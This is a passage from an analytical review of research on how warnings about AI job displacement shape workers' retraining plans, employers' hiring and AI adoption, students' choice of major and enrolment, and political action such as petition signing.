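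Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears have not come true, and that they can rule out anything close to large-scale displacement. The first claim is fair for the period the data cover, but the adverts end in February 2025 and the employment figures in late 2025, whereas a worker who answered in March 2026 was predicting what would happen up to March 2028. The second claim is too strong. For each ten points of predicted AI use, their estimates are consistent with a rise of up to about 0.37 percentage points in the monthly rate at which workers become unemployed, which would be an increase of about a third on the usual rate of around 1.1%.

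The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) found that workers who worried about losing their job to AI expected to save less over the next year than other workers did. The researchers had thought that worried people might save more as a hedge, but perhaps these workers also had less money to spare. This is another correlation, and it concerns expected rather than actual saving. By contrast, *Threats of AI?*, a survey of workers in Luxembourg, linked greater perceived risk from technology with higher contributions to voluntary pension plans.

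### How employers respond

Employers decide whether to replace workers, whom to train and whom to hire, so warnings might matter more if they reached employers. For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) emailed more than 80,000 addresses on Germany's register of tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 and analysed the answers of 1,736 respondents, most of them self-employed. The median firm had nine employees.

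The advisers guessed what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations machines could do. Three randomly chosen groups then each saw either two or all four of the estimates from the institute that Lergetporer and colleagues had also used. The estimates were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Nearly all the advisers (99.3%) had guessed too low for clerks. Those who saw all four estimates raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the occupation.

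Advisers who had seen the estimates didn't change their hiring or dismissal plans. Brüll and colleagues also matched the survey to adverts on Germany's largest aggregator of job vacancies, and found that these advisers posted as many vacancies as those who hadn't seen the estimates. This evidence is unusually valuable because it is observed behaviour, but a firm with nine employees may not advertise a job in most years, so even a real change in hiring would be hard to detect.

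The estimates did change other plans. Advisers expected higher revenue and profit, but hardly any increase in wages. They were more likely to plan training for their staff, and more open to adopting AI. Since a market-wide schedule largely fixes tax advisers' fees, Brüll and colleagues think the advisers expected each clerk to serve more clients. Being told that "machines can do 100% of your core tasks" is a threat to a clerk, but the same message made AI more appealing to employers, who had struggled for years to find clerks.

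Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, found almost the opposite with a more alarming message. In November 2025 they recruited about 2,000 managers, half in the US and half in the UK. Each manager watched one of three videos, all about two minutes long. One covered evidence that AI displaces workers, another covered evidence that it raises productivity, and the control gave neutral facts about AI companies.

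The displacement video lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI, or to argue for it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. This is a large effect for a short video, with about two-thirds of those who watched it scoring below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. At the outset, more than 70% of managers had positive feelings about AI and only 13% expected it to displace workers. The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most managers already believed its message, but it raised support for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations among those whose teams seldom used it.

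Managers who watched the displacement video also planned to have fewer staff, by 0.2 standard deviations. Managers trying to protect their teams from AI would have planned to keep them, and managers trying to replace their teams would have planned to use more AI. Merritt and colleagues favor caution as the explanation, because managers who had been planning to hire cut back most on AI. Two minutes of bad news about jobs may also have made managers gloomier about the economy, leading them to postpone spending on both software and staff. Changes in how managers saw AI's benefits and risks explained the fall in AI plans but not the fall in staffing plans.

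The managers and the tax advisers may have reacted so differently because most of the advisers owned their firms and stood to gain from cheaper work, while middle managers can lose their own jobs too. The messages also differed, since the advisers saw what machines could do and the managers saw evidence that workers were losing out. Merritt and colleagues measured only stated intentions, minutes after the video.

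### Danger with a way out

Few of these messages told people how to protect themselves. In *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility*, Heß and Miano (2026) ran an experiment in which every message did. Starting in November 2024, they invited full-time workers in Germany aged 20 to 50 and analysed 4,506 replies. For each worker, they picked two occupations similar to the worker's own with a higher median wage.

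The control group read nothing. Another group read what the two occupations paid and how easy it would be to find a job in them (the pay message). A third group read whether they would need more training or a licence (the entry message). The danger message warned that workers faced a growing risk of losing their jobs to automation and AI, and gave the share of tasks that machines could do in the worker's own occupation and in each alternative. Two more groups read the danger message together with the pay message or the entry message.

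The control group put their chance of looking for a job in one of the two occupations within a year at 14.4% on average. The pay and entry messages each raised this by about 3.4 percentage points, and the danger message raised it by about 4.8. The pay message raised it among people who had underestimated what the occupations paid, and the entry message among people who had overestimated the barriers. Such mistakes were common. In about a quarter of their answers about alternative occupations, workers wrongly said they would have to retrain.

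These results suggest that useful information about the alternatives can affect people almost as much as a warning. But the combined messages did no better than the warning alone. If the effects had added up, each combination would have raised the chance of searching by about 8.2 points, and Witte's model predicts an even larger rise. The danger and pay messages together raised it by about 5.1 points, and the danger and entry messages together by about 4.5.

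Still, this isn't a clean test of the model. The danger message named two occupations that the worker could move to, so it already included a way to respond, and the extra information could add less. The estimates for the combinations are also imprecise, because each group that read about the danger had only a little over 200 people.

About 1,700 of the participants answered another survey nine months later. People who had read only the danger message put their chance of looking for a job in one of the two occupations 8.1 points above the control group's, a larger difference than the original effect. For people who had read both the danger and entry messages, the difference was under one point. If people in each group replied at the average rate, these figures come from roughly 80 people per group. It is surprising that an effect would grow for nine months without a reminder, and some of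 the growth is probably chance. Still, the result suggests that the effect of a warning with a practical suggestion can last. Heß and Miano have so far reported only intentions, but they can link their survey to official employment records, which would show who actually changed occupation.

| Message and audience | Named a way to prepare? | Gave its cost or payoff? | Stated intentions | Observed behaviour |
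|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks machines can do, German workers (Lergetporer and colleagues) | No | No | More training and retraining among the most exposed | No more requests for course information |
| Job-loss risk in own occupation, US workers (Golin and Rauh) | No | No | More union membership after bad news; no change in retraining | No data |
| 47% of jobs at risk instead of 14%, US and Japanese workers (Aoki and colleagues) | No | No | More AI use in Japan, no change in the US | No data |
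| Danger message, German workers (Heß and Miano) | Yes | No | More job search in the named occupations | No data yet |
| Pay or entry message, German workers (Heß and Miano) | Yes | Yes | More job search in the named occupations | No data yet |
| Share of tasks machines can do, German tax advisers (Brüll and colleagues) | No | No | More staff training and AI use; no change in hiring | No change in vacancies |
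| Evidence of displacement, US and UK managers (Merritt and colleagues) | No | No | Less AI use, fewer staff | No data |

Beliefs about efficacy may explain some of this pattern. People who read a warning without advice seem to have chosen responses they already thought would help. In Lergetporer and colleagues' German control group, 76.7% thought further training was a good way to cope with economic change, and exposed workers who saw the estimate planned more of it. Americans, who may have had less faith in retraining, turned to unions and the government. This explanation is a guess, because none of these researchers measured efficacy beliefs the way Witte recommends, and the experiments differ in their questions, countries and messages.

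Beliefs can't be the whole explanation, though, because workers also face practical obstacles. When Lergetporer and colleagues asked workers why they didn't train, 45.4% cited money, 45.0% a lack of support from their employer, and 35.2% a lack of time. People who had seen the automation estimate cited these obstacles as often as people who hadn't. In Germany, 72% of further training takes place inside companies, and the tax advisers planned more of it for their staff after seeing how much of the work machines could do. If a clerk can't train without the firm's money and time off, showing the estimate to the employer may do more good than showing it to the clerk.

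## Are students changing their plans because of AI warnings?

Students should find it easier than workers to act on a warning about AI, because they are already in training and have to choose a field anyway. Colleges record these choices, so researchers can compare what students say with what they do.

### What students say

In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, a higher-education charity, surveyed 3,801 US students taking associate or bachelor's degrees. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reported that 47% had thought at least a fair amount about changing their field of study because of AI's possible effect on jobs, and that 16% said they had changed. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* breaks the results down by degree type, and Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* lists the fields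 where students were least worried.

| Group | Had thought about changing field because of AI | Said they had changed |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 47% | 16% |
| Associate degree | 56% | 19% |
| Bachelor's degree | 42% | 13% |
| Men | 60% | 21% |
| Women | 38% | 12% |
| Now in vocational programmes | 71% | 26% |
| Now in technology | 70% | 25% |
| Now in business | 54% | – |
| Now in humanities | 54% | – |
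| Now in engineering | 52% | – |
| Now in health care or natural sciences | 34% | – |

The 25% for technology counts students who were in technology programmes when Gallup surveyed them and had already changed their studies because of AI, so it doesn't measure how many left the field. Some may have come from other subjects to learn about AI, and others may have moved within technology, for example from programming to cybersecurity. AI seems to draw some students into the field while making most of those already there wonder whether to leave. Vocational programmes show the same pattern. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI has students rethinking their majors*, point out that many young people see hands-on trades as relatively "AI-proof", yet 71% of vocational students had thought about changing.

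The 16% figure is self-reported, and Gallup recruited the students from a panel that people choose to join. Many students change field in any year, and some who blamed AI would probably have changed anyway. If 13% of all American bachelor's students had moved because of AI, that would be more than a million people. Enrolment totals show far smaller net changes, but they can't rule out moves on that scale because moves in opposite directions cancel out.

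AI also mattered less to students than job prospects in general. Only 12% said concern about AI's effect on the job market was an important reason for enrolling, while 67% of current students in Lumina Foundation and Gallup's *Valued but Out of Reach* (2026) cited expected job opportunities.

### What the enrolment records show

The National Student Clearinghouse collects enrolment records from nearly all US colleges. According to its Research Center's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights*, computing enrolment in spring 2026 was 8.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year institutions and 11.2% lower at two-year ones. Undergraduate enrolment in health subjects rose by 6% to 7%.

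The decline in computing enrolment then steepened. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published on 29 October, put it at 12.4% at four-year institutions, 12.3% at two-year institutions and 10.4% among graduate students, while total enrolment barely changed. The Center will revise these figures in January. Its preliminary report a year earlier covered only about half of the colleges that send it data (National Student Clearinghouse, 2025).

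Zhang and Johnson also report that enrolment in welding, construction and mechanical programmes has risen in recent years, which fits the idea that students are looking for work AI can't do. But students are also signing up to learn about AI. *The computer science major is dying* (Hollingsworth, 2026) describes a psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University who is taking a minor in AI to stand out to graduate programmes. Northwestern University's computer science department has fewer new students of its own but so many from other subjects that it wants to hire three more professors. *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 14,000 students a year take AI-related courses at the University of Florida.

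A student who switches from computer science to psychology and adds an AI minor will appear in enrolment records as leaving computing, even though they are still studying AI. Course numbers can overstate students' interest in AI because colleges require some of these courses. Purdue University, for example, has made AI a graduation requirement, so its students' attendance will show nothing about their plans.

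*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs checked whether students are generally avoiding fields where AI could automate jobs. They scored more than 180 majors by how easily AI could automate the jobs that recent graduates had taken. In the 2025–26 academic year, enrolment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10%, while health care and engineering grew by about 3% on average. The economists found no such pattern before 2024–25.

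The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, reached almost the opposite conclusion. EIG's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* sorts degrees into five groups by how many of the tasks in graduates' usual jobs AI is likely to be good at. Enrolment in the most exposed group was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in engineering and other subjects outweighed the fall in computing.

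That comparison starts five years before ChatGPT and includes most of the computing boom, so it is weak evidence about how students have responded to warnings. The change between 2024 and 2025 is a better test. More exposed degrees tended to do worse that year, but the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (1.9 standard errors from zero, against a usual threshold of about 2). The two analyses' findings therefore differ less than their headlines suggest.

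Much of the remaining disagreement is about engineering. EIG counts it as highly exposed because AI can do or help with many engineering tasks. Goldman's score is meant to measure only replacement, and Lichtenberg describes engineering as a field with lower exposure. A student who switches from computer science to engineering has therefore moved to a less exposed field by Goldman's measure but not by EIG's. Students don't choose by looking up exposure scores. If they did, business enrolment should have fallen along with computing, but EIG found that it rose.

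### Warnings, the job market and the end of a boom

Computing students had several reasons to reconsider their plans at about the same time. They were hearing that AI would soon write most software, recent graduates were struggling to find work, and their departments were overcrowded after years of growth.

The boom in computer science enrolment might have ended without AI. According to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), the number of students on four-year computer science degrees rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then dropped to 206,442 in 2025, still 39% above the 2018 level. At the University of Michigan, the number of computer science majors more than tripled in a decade, to 2,503 in 2023, and has since fallen by 48%. A former teaching assistant there remembered giving each student five minutes of help while a hundred others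 waited. Colleges can also cap admissions to a crowded subject, which lowers enrolment without any student changing their mind.

Hiring has got worse too. Software development is one of the occupations behind the Stanford estimate that employment has fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). AI may have caused part of that fall, but a student who reacts to unemployed friends is responding to AI's present effects, not to a warning about its future ones. For *Opening the Black Box of College Major Choice*, Ersoy and Speer (2022) gave students facts about different majors before ChatGPT existed. Learning that a major's graduates were more likely to have jobs drew students to it, while learning what they earned had no effect.

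Asking students why they changed their plans doesn't separate these causes. A student who says "because of AI" may be thinking of Dario Amodei's forecast or of a sister who has sent out 200 job applications.

Comparing fields and dates helps a little to separate the effect of AI warnings from other causes. Amodei's warning covered entry-level office jobs generally, so it should worry business students about as much as programmers. Over half of business students had thought about changing field, but business enrolment still grew between 2024 and 2025. Computing enrolment fell sharply, but the subject had also overexpanded and faced a bad job market. Health enrolment was already growing before Amodei's forecast of May 2025, and many of the students who started that autumn had chosen their course by the time he made it.

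Warnings may still have sped up the decline in computing enrolment. The Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei told clients that students have usually taken a few years to respond to changes in the job market, because they wait to see how graduates fare, but that they may be responding faster now because AI disruption is so prominent in the news. On this evidence, warnings most likely hastened and deepened a decline that was coming anyway, and had little effect on enrolment in other subjects.

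The fall among graduate students has other causes too. International graduate enrolment fell by 5.9% in autumn 2025 after years of growth, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also cites cost and limits on federal loans for graduate students.

### What an experiment would need to do

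Nobody seems to have finished an experiment that gave students an AI forecast and then recorded what they chose to study. The closest study, *ChatGPT and the Labor Market* (Huseynov, 2023), randomly assigned 716 US students to read optimistic or pessimistic excerpts from a magazine article about ChatGPT and jobs. Before and after reading, the students estimated their chance of earning a starting salary above $59,600, the median for graduates.

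Those who read the pessimistic excerpt lowered their estimate by about 10% on average, and those who read the optimistic one by about 4%. Neither group changed the salary it expected. Huseynov had no group that read about something else, so the effect of reading anything about AI is uncertain. He also didn't ask about changing field. Even so, the result looks similar to those for workers, with some loss of confidence and no sign of changed plans.

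Teenagers in Switzerland choose between an apprenticeship and further schooling at about 15. *'This Time It's Different'* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) found that searches for apprenticeships fell after ChatGPT's launch, most of all for occupations that involve a lot of thinking and language. Employers had had little time to cut places, so this is the best evidence so far that expectations about AI can shift young people's interests even when the job market hasn't worsened. But the drop was a reaction to a new technology and all the news about it, not just to warnings, and searching takes much less commitment than choosing an apprenticeship.

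Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026), in *Generative AI and Career Choices*, asked over 7,000 Swiss adolescents to choose between invented training programmes that differed in pay, access to further training, how much of the work people did with AI, and the risk that technology would replace the whole occupation within five years. That last feature is close to an AI timeline. The adolescents generally disliked working with AI, girls more than boys. They welcomed somewhat more of it if the amount stayed moderate and the risk of replacement didn't rise, and the offer of further training made them more positive. The researchers wanted to learn what adolescents value, not to predict what they would choose.

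Several experiments now under way will measure choices more directly. Cullen et al. (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, are inviting over 100,000 young Danes to take a survey. Participants will be told either that exposure to AI may improve job opportunities or that it may worsen them. Half will also learn what share of the tasks AI can already do in two fields they are considering. The team hopes to link the answers to real applications and enrolment. But because everyone gets either good or bad news, a difference between the groups could come from the warning or from the reassurance.

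Chuan et al. (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, plan to show about 1,500 students at a large state university how AI has affected different occupations, and to show 1,500 others a similar display that groups occupations alphabetically. They will track everyone's declared majors, and later their jobs, in records that run until 2036. This is a strong test of information about AI, but that information mostly covers past changes, so it doesn't separate AI from the present job market. Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, will randomly assign 40 Chinese classrooms and measure which majors students intend to choose.

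To isolate the effect of AI warnings, researchers would need four groups of students. One would read a dated forecast for their own field, such as "AI could do half of entry-level accounting jobs by 2030". Another would read how many of last year's accounting graduates had found work, a third would read both, and a fourth would read about something unrelated. College records a year later would show how many in each group had changed field, and whether the forecast had a larger effect than the hiring figures.

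The sample would have to be large. If 5% of students would change field in a year anyway and the forecast raised this to 7%, researchers would need about 2,200 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Students also talk to one another, so it would be safer to assign whole classes to each group, as Huang's team is doing, but that would require even more students.

### Is changing field a sensible response?

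Changing field protects a student only if AI replaces some occupations and spares others, and the student correctly guesses which. If change takes decades, as the "patient" camp expects, most students who stay in their field will be fine. If AI soon does nearly all office work, moving from computer science to finance won't protect them, and hands-on work may not stay safe for a whole career.

Nobody can predict very well at the moment which degrees will lead to good jobs. Researchers disagree about whether engineering is exposed to AI, and exposure isn't necessarily bad for graduates. EIG cites research on LinkedIn profiles that found students whose courses were more exposed to AI earned more and found jobs faster after ChatGPT's launch.

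A degree also ties people to an occupation less than students think. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes research by John Conlon and Dev Patel in which almost half of employed US graduates say their job isn't closely related to their degree. *What Jobs Come to Mind?* (Conlon and Patel, 2026) also reports that two to four times as many first-year students expect to become doctors, counsellors or journalists as eventually do. So a student who leaves journalism for fear of AI often wouldn't have become a journalist anyway.

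Students who choose a degree based on today's job market will graduate into a different one. Those who chose computing at the peak of the boom are looking for work now, and those who avoid it now will graduate around 2030, when there may be too few programmers for the jobs that remain. The head of Neumont University, which specialises in computing, told MarketWatch that a shortage was possible. He has an interest in recruiting students, but his argument holds if demand for programmers recovers, and AI is the main reason to doubt that it will. Popular alternatives also have limits, and Lichtenberg notes that nursing programmes have few spare places.

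Whether changing field is worthwhile depends mostly on how far a student is into their degree. Suppose a third-year computing student would need an extra year to graduate in another subject, at a cost of $75,000 ($15,000 in tuition and $60,000 in lost salary). If graduating into a collapsed software market would cost them $20,000 a year for ten years, or $200,000, changing pays off only if it cuts their risk of that outcome by more than 37.5 percentage points. No occupational forecast is good enough to justify that much confidence. A first-year student whose credits all carry over pays almost nothing to change, so even a small reduction in risk is worth having.

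Older students can make smaller changes, like taking a minor or a few courses in a second subject. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study at one university, found that most students coped by learning more within computing, including how to use AI tools. Some added biology, economics or business. A programmer who also knows some biology has another way to find work if the forecasts are right, and has lost little if they are wrong.

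## Do warnings of job loss move people to political action?

Students and workers can try to protect themselves from AI by retraining or choosing a different degree, or they can press the government to protect everyone by voting, joining a campaign or signing a petition. Political action usually costs them less than a course, but it works only if many other people also take part. In Menon and Zhang's study, timelines raised worry without raising support for any policy, whereas Golin and Rauh found that bad news about people's own occupations made them want more public spending. Both studies measured only what people said, not what they did.

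### An experiment with a real petition

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) also measured behavior in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the US, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Three randomly chosen groups each read a short speech about automation and AI by a fictional politician, and a control group read nothing.

The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, worse working conditions and lower wages, with most of the gains going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced speech called the effects uncertain and promised both to protect workers and to promote the technology. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing.

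Compared with Amodei's forecast, the pessimistic speech is a mild fear appeal. It gives no date or number and is about workers in general. None of the speeches significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job within five years.

Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and picked any policies they liked from a list of nine. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, which closely matched the three speeches, or decline to sign any. At the end of the survey, those who had chosen a petition got a link to the real page, where they could sign it.

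| | Control group | Pessimistic speech | Balanced speech | Optimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | 64% | +6.7 | +4.0 | −2.6 |
| Would sign any petition | 45% | (+0.8) | −3.5 | −3.0 |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | 17% | (+0.9) | (−1.4) | −2.3 |
| Would sign the balanced petition | 16% | (+0.8) | (+1.3) | (+0.6) |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | 12% | (−0.9) | −3.4 | (−1.3) |

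*Results from Battiston and colleagues. The last three columns show changes from the control group in percentage points. Brackets mark changes small enough to be due to chance.*

The warning made more people want politicians to act, but it didn't clearly make more people willing to sign a petition. The 95% confidence interval for the change in willingness to sign runs from about −1.7 to +3.3 points, so a small rise is possible, but one as large as the 6.7-point rise in demand for intervention is very unlikely.

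One possible reason is that the people the warning persuaded weren't very committed. The warning made readers more likely to mention job losses when they argued for or against intervention, mostly among those who had been optimistic about AI beforehand. Someone who has only just decided that politicians should act may not feel strongly enough to sign a petition. The speech also promised that the politician would protect workers, so anyone who believed the promise had less reason to petition. Battiston and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

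### Does politicising AI put people off?

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is true of the optimistic and balanced speeches, but not the pessimistic one. The optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered willingness to sign a petition by about three points. The optimistic speech's effect is unsurprising, since readers who have just heard that AI will create jobs are likely to be less inclined to sign a petition to protect workers from it. The balanced speech's effect is more interesting, because it made people less willing to sign the optimistic petition without significantly increasing support for the balanced one.

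Battiston and colleagues argue that their results help explain why party leaders have said so little about AI. The leaders' Facebook posts, collected in November 2025, rarely mentioned it. But a politician who wanted to campaign against AI would presumably give the pessimistic speech, which raised demand for intervention without measurably reducing signatures. The speech didn't gain any signatures either, which is a better reason for such a politician to stay quiet.

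The paper also reports that the speeches reduced polarisation, but the pessimistic speech was again an exception. The polarisation index is four times the share of people on the optimistic side multiplied by the share on the pessimistic side. It is 1 if signers split evenly between the optimistic and pessimistic petitions, and 0 if everyone chooses the balanced one. Compared with the control group, the index was 0.095 lower after the balanced speech, 0.037 lower after the optimistic one and 0.013 higher after the pessimistic one.

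In the US, the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered willingness to sign by a statistically significant 5.1 points. In Germany and Italy, the falls were between 1.4 and 3 points and were not statistically significant. The differences between countries weren't significant either, so the true effect may be similar in all three, but the evidence for an effect outside the US is weak.

Some of the effect could also come from differences in who finished the survey. Some people who were given a speech quit when they reached the questions about it, especially younger and less educated people, and the control group had no such questions. When the team gave more weight to respondents who resembled those who quit, the effects became slightly larger, so differences in the traits they could measure probably don't explain the effects.

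### From saying to signing

Across all four groups, 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only 320 did, which is just under 3% of everyone surveyed and about one in fifteen of those who had said they would. Signing was harder than it needed to be. The polling company wouldn't let the team put the link next to the question, so people had to finish a 15-minute survey and then go to another website. Still, 43% is far too high an estimate of how many people are ready to act on AI.

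People who signed a petition favored more moderate ones than people who said they would sign. In the control group, the pessimistic petition was slightly more popular than the balanced one, but on Change.org, 52% of the signatures went to the balanced petition, 36% to the pessimistic one and 12% to the optimistic one. When later asked how the petitions made them feel, people associated the balanced one least with anger and fear, which may have made it the easiest to sign in public.

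Change.org couldn't show which speech a signer had read, so nobody knows whether the warning changed the number of signatures. Even with that information, the study could have detected only a big effect. Each group had about 2,700 people, and 2.8% of them signed, so a speech would have had to raise signing to about 4% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Voting would be easier to study because US states record who votes, though not for whom. Researchers could send a warning to randomly chosen households before an election and then check who turned out.

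Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the population would mean 6.8 million signatures in the US. That figure is too high, because participants were paid to think about AI for fifteen minutes and then given a link, and most Americans won't be. But a small minority can matter in politics if its members are organised and persistent, so it may be more useful to ask which people a warning mobilises than how many.

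In this experiment, the pessimistic speech mostly moved older people. Among those over 65, it raised willingness to sign a petition by 6.7 points, and willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7. Among people not in work or education, many of whom are retired, it raised willingness to sign any petition by 5.1 points. The team looked at about a dozen subgroups, so one or two of these results could be due to chance, but the 7.7-point rise is hard to dismiss because it is four times its standard error. These people have little to lose if AI takes jobs. They may be worried about their children and grandchildren, or may just agree more readily with a speech about how things are getting worse.

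The team surveyed 2,991 of the participants again between December 2024 and January 2025, about two months after the experiment. The groups no longer differed detectably in how much they wanted politicians to intervene or in their support for any policy. A sample of that size would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the 6.7-point effect if it had lasted in full, so most of the effect had probably gone, though a little could have survived.

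The speeches gave people a politician's opinion and hardly any facts, and Battiston and colleagues note that the effects of such prompts tend to fade faster than those of information. A US presidential election and the collapse of the German government had also given people other things to think about. By contrast, Heß and Miano's warning, which gave workers facts, still seemed to affect their intentions nine months later.

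In the follow-up, about half of participants said they had become or would become politically active on automation and AI, mostly by talking about it with family, friends and colleagues.

### Which policies do worried people want?

The pessimistic speech increased people's desire for action much more than it changed their views on particular policies. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution (such as a universal basic income) and education. Among the 10,877 people who passed an attention check, support for education and training rose by 3.3 points after the pessimistic speech and 5.7 points after the optimistic one. Apparently any mention of the subject makes people slightly more supportive of most remedies. A tax on firms that use robots was one of the few policies on which the pessimistic and optimistic speeches clearly moved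 opinion in different directions.

People who fear for jobs may agree that something should be done but disagree about what. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) studied people's causal beliefs about AI, meaning how they think it affects the economy. In November 2023, the researchers showed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians a short video about ChatGPT and told them about a company that was adopting generative AI. They then asked how this would affect the company's profits, the demand for its products, the quality and price of those products, the number of workers it employed, their skills and wages, and the inequality among them.

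The team sorted people with latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups who give similar patterns of answers. They settled on four groups:

| Group | Share | What they expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | It replaces workers' skills, lowers wages and hiring, and makes products worse and dearer. Only companies gain. |
| Complementers | 33.5% | It makes workers better at their jobs and improves products. |
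| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know. |
| Skeptics | 12% | It makes little difference to anything. |

Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular policies across the groups. Beyond that, Substituters were more likely than Complementers to want to tax and regulate AI and to reduce immigration, especially of low-skilled workers. Complementers were more likely to want investment in education and retraining. So the people who expect the most damage from AI tend to favour keeping existing jobs as they are, while the people who expect it to help are readier to pay for workers to adapt. (The pattern isn't perfectly neat, since Complementers were also keener to restrict trade.)

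The labels can mislead, because Complementers also tended to expect companies to hire fewer people. So a forecast that AI will cut entry-level jobs wouldn't contradict what either of the two biggest groups already believes. The groups disagree about whether the remaining workers will be better off.

Disagreement over what to do could explain why warnings raise demand for political action in general but only slightly raise support for particular policies. If seven more people in a hundred decide that politicians should act, but they are split between a robot tax, retraining and less immigration, no single policy will gain more than a few percentage points. An experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's could easily miss a change that small.

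Borwein and colleagues' results are correlations, so they can't show that a warning that turned a Complementer into a Substituter would also change which policies that person wanted. In the one randomised part of their study, telling some participants about AI's possible benefits for different kinds of workers made no substantial difference to what they expected, which suggests such beliefs are hard to change. People who believe AI replaces workers may also be more likely to withdraw from politics, since *Perceiving AI as labour-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2025) links that belief to lower satisfaction with democracy among Europeans.

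### Seeing AI at work

Using AI is a stronger experience than reading a speech about it. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had 1,041 working-age people in the UK do three office tasks in July 2023: improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

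After using ChatGPT, Haslberger and colleagues' participants placed themselves further to the left, though they were no more afraid for their jobs on average. Political scientists have often assumed that technology changes people's politics through that fear, which leads workers to want more help from the state. Participants became more supportive of government training programmes, and perhaps of job guarantees and unemployment benefits. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as good for people like them and good on balance, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it.

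Haslberger and colleagues call this a sociotropic response, meaning one that comes from concern for society rather than for oneself. In their account, people who had found ChatGPT useful expected to do well out of it but thought others might not, and wanted the government to help those people. This is plausible, but the study didn't directly test whether concern for others was the cause. The shift to the left may also be partly an effect of question order, because people rated their politics just after answering questions about jobs, benefits and training. Someone who has just endorsed all three may feel obliged to call themselves left-wing.

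The effects also differed between men and women. ChatGPT raised men's support for unemployment benefits by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and lowered women's by about the same amount. The rise in support for training came entirely from men. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, and men were over-represented. With equal numbers of men and women, the average effect might have been smaller.

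Watching AI do one's own job may have a different effect from using it as a helper. Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment by Massimo Anelli and three co-authors, *What If You See It?* (2025), in which workers watched a video of a large language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video affected, and presumably raised, their support for policies that restrict the technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but it didn't affect their support for ordinary redistribution. Haslberger and colleagues cite a similar result from Spain, where Aina Gallego and colleagues (2022) found that information about the risks of technology made people more supportive of slowing it down, but no more supportive of compensating those who lose out.

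People who used AI wanted less restriction on it and more help for others. People who heard about its risks wanted more restriction but not more help, and the same was probably true of people who watched it do their own work. This fits Hartley and colleagues' idea that workers see AI as helping them with some tasks and replacing them in others. If this is right, campaigners who want limits on AI would do better to show people what it can do in their own occupation than to talk about the economy.

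Information about people's own jobs doesn't always change their political views, however. Baobao Zhang's earlier experiments on automation included such information, as Haslberger and colleagues point out, but left policy preferences unchanged.

### What has changed since 2024

All of these surveys about AI predate Amodei's forecast of May 2025. Haslberger and colleagues did their fieldwork when most people had never used ChatGPT, and University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that people may come to feel more at risk as employers adopt AI. Some of that has happened. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Nearly three-quarters don't, so most workers would probably still think a general warning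 was about somebody else.

In late 2023, Americans who thought AI complements workers were more likely to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020, while those who thought it replaces workers were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump. Borwein and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has since allied itself closely with the big AI companies, although many Republican voters think AI replaces workers. These voters could come to like AI because their party does, or they could press the party to change course. Borwein and colleagues think Republican politicians might avoid the problem by turning voters' anger towards immigration, as populist parties did with earlier waves of automation.

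Most Americans support action in principle, with 86% telling the Quinnipiac University Poll in September 2026 that they supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But legislators had done little about mass job loss by the spring. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, which compiled the AI bills proposed in US states over three years, found in May that most of the bills about work would limit how employers can use AI to monitor staff or to decide whom to hire and fire. None dealt with job losses on the scale that Amodei has forecast.

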